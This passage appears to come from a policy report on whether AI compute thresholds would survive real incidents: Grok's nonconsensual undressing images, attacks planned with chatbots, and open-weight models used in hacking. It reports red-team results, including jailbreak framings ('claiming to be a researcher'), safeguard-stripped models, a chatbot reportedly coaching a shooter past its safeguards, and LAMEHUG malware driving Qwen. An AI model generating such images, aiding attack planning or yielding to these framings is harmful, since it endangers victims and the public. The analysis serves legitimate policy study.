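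The services rarely disclose which model they run. When San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites in August 2024, he alleged that they relied on adapted open-source image models. The best known of these is Stable Diffusion, which researchers in Munich and the companies Runway and Stability AI released with open weights in 2022. Its image-generating network has under a billion parameters and runs on a gaming PC.

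The six-times-parameters formula is for language models and doesn't fit an image generator, but the hardware method does. The model card for Stable Diffusion's first version gives 150,000 hours of A100 time. Heim and Koessler's figure for that chip is 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, which has 168 hours:

(150,000 ÷ 168) × (1.9 × 10^20) ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 operations

That is an upper limit, and at a more realistic 30 to 50 per cent of the chip's rated speed, the count is between 5 × 10^22 and 9 × 10^22.

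| | Operations | Multiple of the 1.7 × 10^23 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, first version | 1.7 × 10^23 at most | 1 |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | about 59 |
| US state thresholds | 10^26 | about 590 |

On the lower counts, the American threshold is more than a thousand times higher. The gap has probably narrowed because newer open image models are larger, but their developers seldom publish training compute. Even an image generator trained with more than 10^26 operations might fall outside the American laws, because those laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose one.

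Turning a general image model into an undressing tool takes very little compute. Hobbyists add sexual content by fine-tuning on a few hundred or a few thousand pictures. A full day of fine-tuning on one A100 uses at most 2.7 × 10^19 operations, less than a six-thousandth of what the original training could have taken.

One compute figure in European law is close to the amount used to train these models. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can produce text, speech, images from text or video from text. The first version of Stable Diffusion used almost exactly that amount, and whether it falls above or below the line depends on how heavily its chips were used. Crossing the line brings duties such as documentation and a copyright policy, which have little to do with preventing sexual deepfakes.

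### Grok

The scandal that began in late December 2025 involved a very different tool: Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which also owned the social network X. Users could reply to someone's photograph on X and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini or remove their clothes, and Grok would post the result publicly. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describes a "deluge" of such images, including some of minors.

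Researchers at AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Just over half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly, and 81 per cent of those showed people who presented as women. Musk at first treated the trend as a joke and asked Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini, according to Techdirt. After the press reported that users were doing this to children, he warned that those users would "suffer consequences". On 15 January X said that it had put measures in place to stop the practice. Atherton's list includes a Grok case from two weeks later, in which users asked it to unredact photographs of women and children in the Epstein files.

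The reasons undressing apps escape frontier AI laws didn't apply to xAI. Outside estimates put Grok 4, its main model of 2025, at around 5 × 10^26 operations, although xAI hasn't published the compute behind its image generator. With X's revenue included, xAI was well above California's size threshold. Grok was a hosted model, so xAI could restrict it overnight, and more or less did. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, during the scandal. But fake images of individual people fall far below its minimum-harm threshold, and the state's attorney general opened his investigation of xAI under other laws.

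The Take It Down Act was of limited use too. Its 48-hour duty would not take effect for another four months. Its criminal offence was already in force, but it covers only images that show uncovered intimate parts or sexual conduct, so it does not cover a convincing picture of a classmate in a bikini. Police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them, according to Techdirt. Some victims are suing xAI, and xAI has sued one of its users.

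The Senate responded in January by passing the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue people who make or share sexual deepfakes. Minnesota went further and banned nudification technology itself. Its law affects developers more directly than any other American measure, and is also the most vulnerable in court. xAI sued to block it, and Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who dislikes Grok, agrees with the company that the law violates the First Amendment because it is far too broad.

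### The British response

In Britain the case went to Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act. Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, a week after first contacting the company, and kept it open after X announced its fix. It is investigating whether X, as a platform, did enough to protect people in Britain from illegal content. In an update of 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act covers services where users share things with each other, but may not cover a chatbot that a person uses alone unless it searches the web or produces pornography. The Act could therefore cover an image on X but not the same image in a separate app.

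Ofcom's reply to a freedom of information request, *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*, confirmed that Ofcom had so far issued no contravention notice to X or xAI. Ofcom doesn't seem to have published an outcome since.

In February 2026, British ministers also brought into force a 2025 law that made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. This goes further than the American Act, which requires publication. The government has confirmed plans to ban nudification tools as well. Burton, in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes*, raises the question of whether such a ban would cover a multi-purpose system like Grok. A ban that defines the tools by their purpose would not cover a general chatbot, but one that defines them by what they can do might cover Photoshop.

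### The European ban

The EU's Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. The European Commission opened an investigation of Grok under that law in late January 2026. The EU was also considering amendments to its AI Act. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed an "omnibus" to simplify the Act and postpone parts of it. The proposal did not mention sexual images, but the Parliament and the member states added a ban after the Grok incident.

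As a result, the European Union adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in July 2026. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

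For a company that puts a system on the market, the ban applies in either of two situations:

1. Generating such material is the system's intended purpose.
2. The system's design or abilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the company hasn't built in reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The ban covers a nudify site because of the site's purpose. It would have covered Grok, as it worked at New Year, by the other route, at least where the images showed nudity. It applies to users only if they use a system in order to make the prohibited material.

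The ban does not depend on training compute. Euronews (2026) described it as making developers of "large-scale AI models" directly responsible, which is true but misleading, because the final text has no size condition and applies equally to a one-person app. Under the foreseeability route, a regulator asks what the system will readily produce, then what the company did to prevent it, which makes this route a capability trigger with an allowance for safeguards.

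The ban is harder to apply to open models. In April, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a Berlin advocacy group, warned that a ban could overreach and make open-source providers liable when other people misuse or jailbreak their systems. The final text partly addresses this concern. If somebody has to retrain a model before it will undress people in images, that presumably counts as significant technical modification, and the original developer isn't liable. The recitals also say that corrective measures should take account of how a system was released. But the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to prohibited practices, so the ban covers anyone who publishes an already adapted undressing tool, though that person may be hard to find if they are known only by a username on a file-sharing site.

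The ban's recitals also exclude partially nude pictures that don't show intimate parts, so much of what AI Forensics counted as minimal attire would remain legal. Enforcement is uneven. The EU's AI Office supervises systems built into very large platforms, which covers Grok on X, but national authorities are responsible for most small apps. The week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Soares (2026) had raised similar doubts in June in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*.

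The EU's omnibus left the 10^25 compute threshold in Article 51 of the AI Act unchanged. It amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them. It also restates the Commission's existing power to adjust the threshold without a new law. The EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems but kept the timetable for those on the largest models, as the National Law Review and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* both note.

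| Response | Attaches to | Compute term |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, criminal offence (US) | The act of publishing or threatening to publish | None |
| Take It Down Act, 48-hour removal (US) | The platform | None |
| DEFIANCE Act (US, passed by the Senate only) | The act of making or sharing | None |
| Minnesota nudification ban | The tool | None |
| Offence of creating a sexual deepfake (UK) | The act of making | None |
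| Online Safety Act investigation of X (UK) | The platform | None |
| Digital Services Act investigation (EU) | The platform | None; the strictest duties depend on user numbers |
| AI Act ban (EU) | The tool, its developer and its user | None |
| AI Act systemic-risk duties (EU) | The developer | 10^25, unchanged |

### Does this precedent reach a disaster?

The response to sexual deepfakes may be a poor guide to what would follow an attack that killed hundreds of people. A sexual deepfake injures one person at a time, and existing laws already covered similar conduct. Maryland punished the distribution of intimate images with up to two years in prison before Congress acted, and in 2025 it extended that law to AI fakes, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *FTC sends warning letters to 12 nudify AI websites* (2026). The Take It Down Act mostly made a familiar state crime federal and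 set a removal deadline for platforms. Murder is already illegal everywhere, so after a massacre planned with AI, another law against it would satisfy few people, and legislators would turn to regulating AI companies.

The objection seems right about the American Act, so the Act is weak evidence. The European ban is better evidence. Legislators acknowledged in its recitals that the same conduct may already be a crime, but they still targeted the companies that supply the tools, as the objection predicts they would after a disaster. They added a test of what the system produces and how well the company guards against it, alongside the compute trigger. Illinois similarly enacted its compute trigger six months after the Grok scandal.

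The European test may not carry over easily to biological weapons or loss of control. An inspector can find out whether a system undresses people by giving it a photograph and looking at the result, which appears in seconds and is itself the harm. For biological weapons, the system's output is advice, and only laboratory work can show whether the advice is correct. With loss of control, a system might behave well in the test and badly afterwards. Legislators would therefore have much less confidence in a capability trigger for these risks, and more reason to keep a crude compute threshold as well.

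The deepfake laws don't show how compute thresholds would fare after visibly failing at their intended purpose. Nobody expected a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations to catch a nudify app, so the thresholds lost no credibility when they didn't. A mass-casualty attack carried out with a model below the threshold would be different, because the thresholds are meant to prevent such attacks.

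## Extremist and mass-violence attacks planned with AI help

The attacks that investigators have linked to AI so far killed far fewer people than the disasters compute triggers were written for. As far as anyone can tell, the attackers mostly used well-known chatbots rather than small models on their own machines.

On 17 May 2025 Guy Bartkus, 25, set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He died and four bystanders went to hospital. The criminal complaint attributed the attack to his belief that people should not be born without their consent. The known details of his AI use come from the case against Daniel Park. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* accused Park of shipping and paying for a chemical used to make explosives. CBS News put the amount at about 180 pounds. Park stayed with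 Bartkus for about two weeks in the winter before the attack, and prosecutors said the two men ran experiments in the garage. Three days before Park arrived, Bartkus researched powerful explosives on what prosecutors called "an AI chat application", according to Long Beach Post's *Washington man allegedly motivated by anti life ideology*.

Prosecutors didn't name the application, but they had records of what Bartkus asked it. That makes a hosted service more likely than an open-weight model on his laptop, though a seized computer could hold records too. The AI seems to have contributed much less than his accomplice, Park, who supplied the materials and helped with the experiments. Park died in custody in June 2025, so the evidence was never tested at trial.

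SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* cites Finnish court records showing that a 16-year-old used ChatGPT, OpenAI's hosted chatbot, to research a stabbing attack. He wounded three girls at a school in May 2025.

The 2026 case with the largest political effect is the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, where the attacker killed eight people in February, most of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account the previous June over violent conversations, but decided they didn't justify calling the police. In September a journalist at the American magazine Mother Jones published some of the shooter's exchanges with ChatGPT. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the exchanges showed the chatbot teaching the shooter how to get around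 its safeguards, and that the journalist was still waiting for answers from OpenAI. These details come from the press and no court has examined them, so they are weaker evidence than the Finnish records.

Montreal police arrested a teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, and alleged that he had used AI to plan it. They haven't said which tool. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026) opens with the case and identifies at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI.

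### Counting the cases

The widest count comes from *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), published on 1 July by Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works with governments and technology companies. It reports more than 30 public cases in which AI served as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths. One appears to be the November 2025 explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi. McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports the organisation's finding that a group aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion.

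The count shows that attackers use many different AI tools and that some of their attacks succeed. The 70 deaths happened in attacks where somebody consulted an AI system, but the count can't show that those people would be alive without AI, because nobody knows what the attackers would have done with a search engine. As more people use chatbots, more attackers will too, even if the chatbots add nothing to the attacks.

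The count probably also overrepresents hosted models. A chatbot company keeps records that police can request, whereas a person running an open model offline leaves traces only on their own devices. Arrests also lag behind events by months or years, so the tracker may show what attackers were using a year or two ago. The tracker is therefore poor evidence that attackers don't use open models.

The cases average a little over two deaths each. All the deaths in the tracker combined would only just pass the 50 deaths or serious injuries that California's law requires from a single incident.

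### What the models will answer

Tech Against Terrorism also tested models directly. In the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, testers sent harmful requests to 23 open-weight and four closed models, ranging from 7 billion parameters to large flagships, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Each request was a single question in English, and the testers didn't follow up or retry after a refusal. Some requests stated an intention to cause harm, some gave research as the reason, and others gave no reason. The testers counted as "uplift" only what went beyond what a competent person could collect by searching the web in a similar time.

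About a third of the responses gave usable uplift, which some accounts misreport as a third of the models. The models refused outright 57 per cent of the time, and in another 15 per cent of cases they refused at first but then supplied the content anyway. When the user claimed to be a researcher, compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent, although the technical content of the request was the same. The models refused about 80 per cent of questions about explosives, but only about a third of those about some other kinds of weapon.

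Safety did not depend mainly on whether a model was open or closed. Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, ranked safest along with Falcon3, a family of open models from Abu Dhabi with at most 10 billion parameters. China's MiniMax came close behind. The sample included only four closed models, so the comparison is weak, but it fits other tests. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published the results of an undercover test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, all hosted products of very large companies. All four helped staff who posed as members of the public to plan an attack on the power grid and a bombing meant to kill many people, according to *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026).

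But the open models differ in that people can remove the safeguards from published weights. The pilot included two models altered in this way, which complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests and raised the headline figure. If each model answered the same number of questions, and every compliant answer from those two counted as uplift, the share for the other 25 models would be about 28 per cent.

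In October, Tech Against Terrorism published results for more than 130 models, of which three in five failed. A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100 overall, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The failure rate therefore can't be compared with the one-third from July.

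In the October test, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 97 in its original form and about 3 with its safeguards removed, according to Anadolu's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi*. Both versions took roughly 7 × 10^23 operations to train, less than a hundredth of the American compute threshold. Training compute may indicate how much a model knows, but it doesn't predict whether the model will share that knowledge with a terrorist.

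### Do terrorists gain new powers or only save time?

These tests measure what a model will tell an attacker but not whether its answers make the attacker more dangerous, which many terrorism specialists doubt. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue that generative AI saves terrorists time but has given them few new abilities. Attackers could already study a target from a laptop, and a language model lets them do it faster. The model also produces false information, and its records may expose the attackers. Chemical and biological weapons still take skill and practice that no chatbot supplies. Al-Qaeda put considerable resources into them in the 1990s and early 2000s and has yet to show that it can use them operationally. Glazzard and his colleagues argue that terrorists seldom use the most advanced knowledge and prefer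 cheap, reliable things that are easy to adapt, such as the pocket parking-meter timer that the Provisional IRA built into bombs in the 1970s.

Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* takes a similar view of the Islamic State. The group learned to build car bombs by trial and error, and the bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017 because so many of its engineers were dead. A manual or a chatbot wouldn't have replaced them. In June 2025 a magazine from the group's Afghan branch declared the use of AI a religious duty for every believer, then retracted the claim. The magazine's practical advice was shallow and included business ideas such as modest fashion. Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes the worst scenarios worse but the likely ones only moderately worse. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington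 think tank CSIS, expects an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

The best field evidence comes from Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, who interviewed former members of Boko Haram and its offshoot, the Islamic State West Africa Province, about their use of ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek. They described specialised units and internal training, and used the tools to plan attacks and fix weapons, according to ADF Magazine. This is more organised than sceptics might expect, but the uses were conventional, and some were disastrous for the users. Fighters who used AI to help copy a motorcycle jump from a film lost 18 men in training, and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Juelich still takes the former members' enthusiasm as a warning, because some said the group had earlier considered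 mass-casualty weapons.

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, accepts nearly all of Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin's reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if terrorists want tools that are cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect, a capable open model without safeguards, running on private hardware, suits them almost perfectly. It needs no account, and no company can read the conversation or cut the user off. Hadley concedes that the largest open models, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are too big to run at home. But somebody in a permissive country could host a copy without safeguards for anyone who wants it.

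He also argues that a model can matter without revealing anything the attacker couldn't have found elsewhere, because a person drifting towards violence may need encouragement, or an answer to a doubt, more than instructions. A British court case supports this. Police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. Chail treated a chatbot as his girlfriend and had discussed with it his plan to kill the Queen. No model had been trained with even 10^25 operations at the time, so whatever Chail got from the chatbot did not require that much training compute.

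Hadley's reply makes a stronger case about which models terrorists could use than about which ones they do use. Open models with their safeguards removed have been easy to download for years, yet the documented attackers mostly used ChatGPT, perhaps because it was already on their phones. Attackers may move to open models if companies get better at refusing and reporting dangerous requests. Some could have done so already, since the known cases are biased towards hosted tools.

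Glazzard and his co-authors say that spending on countering AI terrorism takes money from other counterterrorism work. Hadley, on the other side, makes the same complaint about spending to prevent AI systems from escaping human control, which he considers very improbable, though he gives no estimate. Legislators will probably consult counterterrorism specialists after an attack. If those specialists share Hadley's view, legislators may pay little attention to the case for a rule aimed at loss of control.

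### Why the frontier laws don't apply

The Tumbler Ridge shooter used ChatGPT, the main product of one of the largest AI companies, so the compute trigger may well have been met. OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute, and the model behind ChatGPT in mid-2025 could have been above or below California's threshold of 10^26, but it was very likely above Europe's 10^25. OpenAI also earns far more than the $500 million in California's size test. California's law still wouldn't treat the shooting as a catastrophe, because eight people died and even the total of dead and wounded falls far short of the law's minimum-harm test.

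California's definition of catastrophic risk also covers only certain kinds of incident: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. It doesn't cover attacks that people carry out with guns or conventional bombs. It also excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. A company could therefore use the sceptics' argument as a defence, and the pilot's comparison with web searches is close to the one a court would have to make.

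| Attack | Model above 10^26 | Kind of incident on California's list | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palm Springs, 2025 | Unknown | No | No |
| Tumbler Ridge, 2026 | Possibly | No | No |
| Imagined: a shooting with 60 deaths, planned with a flagship chatbot | Yes | No | Yes |
| Imagined: a poison-gas attack with 60 deaths, with expert help from a small open model | No | Yes | Yes |

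Only the attack in the last row escapes the law's coverage because of the compute threshold. Lowering the threshold would not change whether the law covers the first three.

### What legislators have proposed

The American proposals have little to do with any one attack. Representative August Pfluger introduced the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act in February 2025, before the Palm Springs bombing. The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess every year how terrorist organisations use generative AI, and the House passed it that November by voice vote, according to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025). The bill places no duty on developers. After the Government Accountability Office's findings, Senator Maggie Hassan called on Congress to act on AI safety, according to KFBK News Radio's *AI Chatbots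 Generate Terror Plans, GAO Report Finds* (2026).

Canada went further in June 2026, four months after Tumbler Ridge, when the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. Osler expects it to be among the first Canadian statutes to put safety duties directly on the operators of AI chatbots, according to *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026). The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) says an operator would have to reduce the risk that its chatbot communicates harmful content or behaves harmfully, and take emergency measures in a crisis. Crises include violence as well as self-harm and suicide, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). A new Digital Safety Commission would audit the companies and penalise those that don't comply.

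The duties apply to the service and its operator, regardless of training compute. An earlier online harms bill, which died in January 2025, covered social media but not chatbots. Tumbler Ridge was surely one reason for adding them, though worry about children and chatbots was growing anyway. The government describes the bill as covering only "certain" chatbot services, and DLA Piper (2026) noted that it leaves most of the details to later regulations, so the changes are probably several years away.

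The September reports about the shooter's conversations led British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, to ask Ottawa to change the Criminal Code so that somebody is accountable for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). In June she had welcomed the bill but said that it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). Four days after her request, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it wasn't clear whether he meant C-34 or a new bill (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

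Marc Miller, the minister responsible for C-34, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before a House of Commons committee in late November, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). He was talking about hate on platforms, which was not the subject of the September reports. Much of the argument over the bill concerns its ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, thinks the government will struggle to defend in committee. The bill's chatbot duties may pass or fail with that ban, which is unrelated to the shooting.

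In C-34, legislators responded to an attack involving a hosted chatbot by focusing on the company that could see the conversations and might have called the police. If the next attacker runs an open model on a laptop, there will be no such company, and C-34's emergency measures won't apply to anyone. C-34 can't show whether legislators would give up a compute trigger after an attack, because Canada didn't have one.

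## Open-weight models in cyberattacks, from small coding models to Kimi K3

The known extremist attackers mostly used hosted chatbots. Hackers linked to the Russian state have already built an open-weight model into an attack.

On 10 July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's cyber-response team, identified a phishing campaign against government bodies. The hackers used a compromised email account to send a ZIP file disguised as a ministry document. The file contained a program called LAMEHUG, according to Security Affairs' *LameHug*. On a victim's computer, the program sent task descriptions to a language model and ran the commands the model returned, which collected details of the machine and copied documents from it. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, lists the model as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

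CERT-UA linked the campaign to APT28, a Russian military hacking group, with moderate confidence. In June, Google had seen the same group using a program it calls PROMPTSTEAL, which Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) connects with CERT-UA's discovery. Joyce's *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* (2025) reports that PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware Google had observed querying a language model in live operations.

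The model's contribution was modest. A competent programmer could have written the commands into the malware beforehand, and Google regarded the program as immature. LAMEHUG is therefore weak evidence about dangerous AI, but it is better evidence about which models hackers will use, because a state with plenty of resources chose a free, medium-sized model.

Alibaba's model has 32 billion parameters, just above the RAND study's line for a low-compute model. If Alibaba trained it on 15 trillion tokens, as in the example in the first section, the formula gives:

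6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 operations

That is 29 per cent of the European threshold of 10^25 and about 1/35 of the American threshold of 10^26. The token count is an assumption, but the conclusion hardly depends on it, because Alibaba would have needed about 52 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold and about 520 trillion to reach the American one.

LAMEHUG reached the model through Hugging Face's hosted service. Hugging Face could have cut the hackers off, but only from its own copy. They could then have moved to a rented server, or to one of the exposed home machines that SentinelLABS found running models from the same Qwen family. Google's analysts told Axios that they were closely watching the malware's reliance on an open model. Google can close the accounts of hackers who misuse Gemini, its own hosted model.

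### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost 90 times as many as the Qwen model. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, began offering it as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model scored close to the best American models then on sale. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, it scored 88.3, against 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

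Kimi K3 is too large to run on a laptop. Moonshot stores each parameter in about half a byte, so the weights take up roughly 1.4 terabytes. NVIDIA (2026) tested the model on eight of its GB300 data-centre chips. Companies and governments can afford that hardware, and so can criminal groups willing to rent servers.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test models for their governments, jointly assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability. CAISI (2026) published the preliminary results on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. In one test, models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, got to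 step 11.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The best American models did so in six and seven out of ten. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once somebody directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had built in a route to the end.

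A second test covered 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 per cent. But it never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Kimi K3 was well behind the American models, but these results understate how useful it would be to a criminal. The testers measured the American models' full ability by switching off their safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so its scores are close to what any user could get from it.

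A one-in-ten success rate is still a concern, because a criminal could afford to attack ten different companies. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens at launch (Fortune, 2026), so an attempt would cost at most $1,500, and much less if most of the tokens were cheaper input. Real defenders would notice some of the failed attempts, but the test can't measure how many.

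Open models have kept improving since. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. That was March or April 2026, around when UK AISI observed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began, in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Which side of the threshold is Kimi K3 on?

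The training compute of Kimi K3 is unknown. NVIDIA, which offers a trial version, lists the size of the model's training data as undisclosed. Because Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, only its 104 billion active parameters count in the formula. Counting only pre-training, Moonshot would have crossed 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 160 trillion.

Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the predecessor of Kimi K3, on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). The model has 32 billion active parameters, so training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, nearly the same as the estimate for the Qwen model. Training Kimi K3 on the same amount of text would have taken 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just short of the European threshold of 10^25. Developers have been using more data for each active parameter every year, and reinforcement learning adds to the total, so Kimi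 K3 is very likely above the threshold.

The American threshold is harder to call. Moonshot trained the model on a cluster of 20,000 NVIDIA chips from Alibaba's cloud, according to The Next Web, which cites a Bloomberg report. Bloomberg's sources identified the chips as H200s, though Alibaba disputes the type. An H200's rated speed is about 10^15 operations a second, so the cluster could perform:

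20,000 × 10^15 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 operations a day

At a realistic 30 to 50 per cent of that speed, it would pass 10^25 in under three weeks but take four to six months to reach 10^26. Moonshot could have reached either level. The White House also alleges that the company had access to faster chips elsewhere, which would shorten these times.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
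| Developer | Alibaba, China | Moonshot AI, China |
| Parameters in total | 32 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Parameters active for each token | 32 billion | 104 billion |
| Training compute | About 2.9 × 10^24 (estimate) | Unknown |
| EU threshold, 10^25 | Below | Very likely above |
| US state thresholds, 10^26 | Far below | Possibly above |

### Why crossing the line may not help

A compute trigger doesn't apply to the Qwen model but may well apply to Kimi K3, where the difficulty is what regulators could do next.

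The EU AI Act's rules apply to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, unless its model is open-source and doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Moonshot could comply by shutting down its own service and deleting its download page, but people who had already downloaded the weights would still have them and could upload them again.

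Moonshot would probably have only the lighter duties under California law, even if training Kimi K3 took more than 10^26 operations. Fortune reported that the company's annual recurring revenue had passed $200 million by its May funding round. That is well under the $500 million threshold in the state's size test, unless one of Moonshot's larger backers, such as Alibaba, counted as an affiliate.

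The British and American governments knew before 27 July that Kimi K3 could sometimes carry out a whole simulated attack and that its safeguards didn't prevent it from trying. Moonshot published the weights anyway, and neither government had an obvious legal way to stop a company in Beijing. A compute trigger could have required Moonshot to hand over information, but the testers already had the most useful part of that information. They had chosen the model without a threshold, presumably because it was getting so much attention.

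Lowering the threshold would not solve this problem. Alibaba is also in China, so a threshold low enough to cover its coding model would face the same jurisdictional limit.

Export controls on chips are the only compute-based measure that can affect a foreign developer before it trains anything. A White House official alleged that Moonshot built Kimi K3 with banned NVIDIA chips and by distilling American models, but NVIDIA's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan's *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). If the allegation is true, the controls didn't stop Moonshot from building a model close to the frontier, though they may have delayed it or made it smaller.

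### Capable models that stay under the line

Once weights are public, other people can build on them cheaply. In August 2026, a month after Moonshot published Kimi K3, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) described in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* how their company, Applied Compute, had trained the model further as a coding agent. The company sells this kind of fine-tuning as a service.

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, and the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations.

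Anyone modifying Kimi K3 might well have to use the fallback threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is more than the estimated training compute of the Qwen model. A thousand A100s running at their rated speed would need four months to reach it. Removing Kimi K3's safeguards would take a tiny fraction of that compute, so whoever removed them wouldn't legally become the model's provider.

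Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, widens the gap further. Suppose a company takes the 30-billion-parameter model from the first section, which took 2.7 × 10^24 operations to train, and trains it further on 10 billion tokens written by Kimi K3:

generating the text: 2 × (1.04 × 10^11) × 10^10 ≈ 2.1 × 10^21 operations

training on it: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^10 = 1.8 × 10^21 operations

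Together these add about 0.15 per cent to the smaller model's original count, so it stays below both thresholds however much it learns. The text would cost $150,000 at Moonshot's launch price, and a company running its own copy could pay less.

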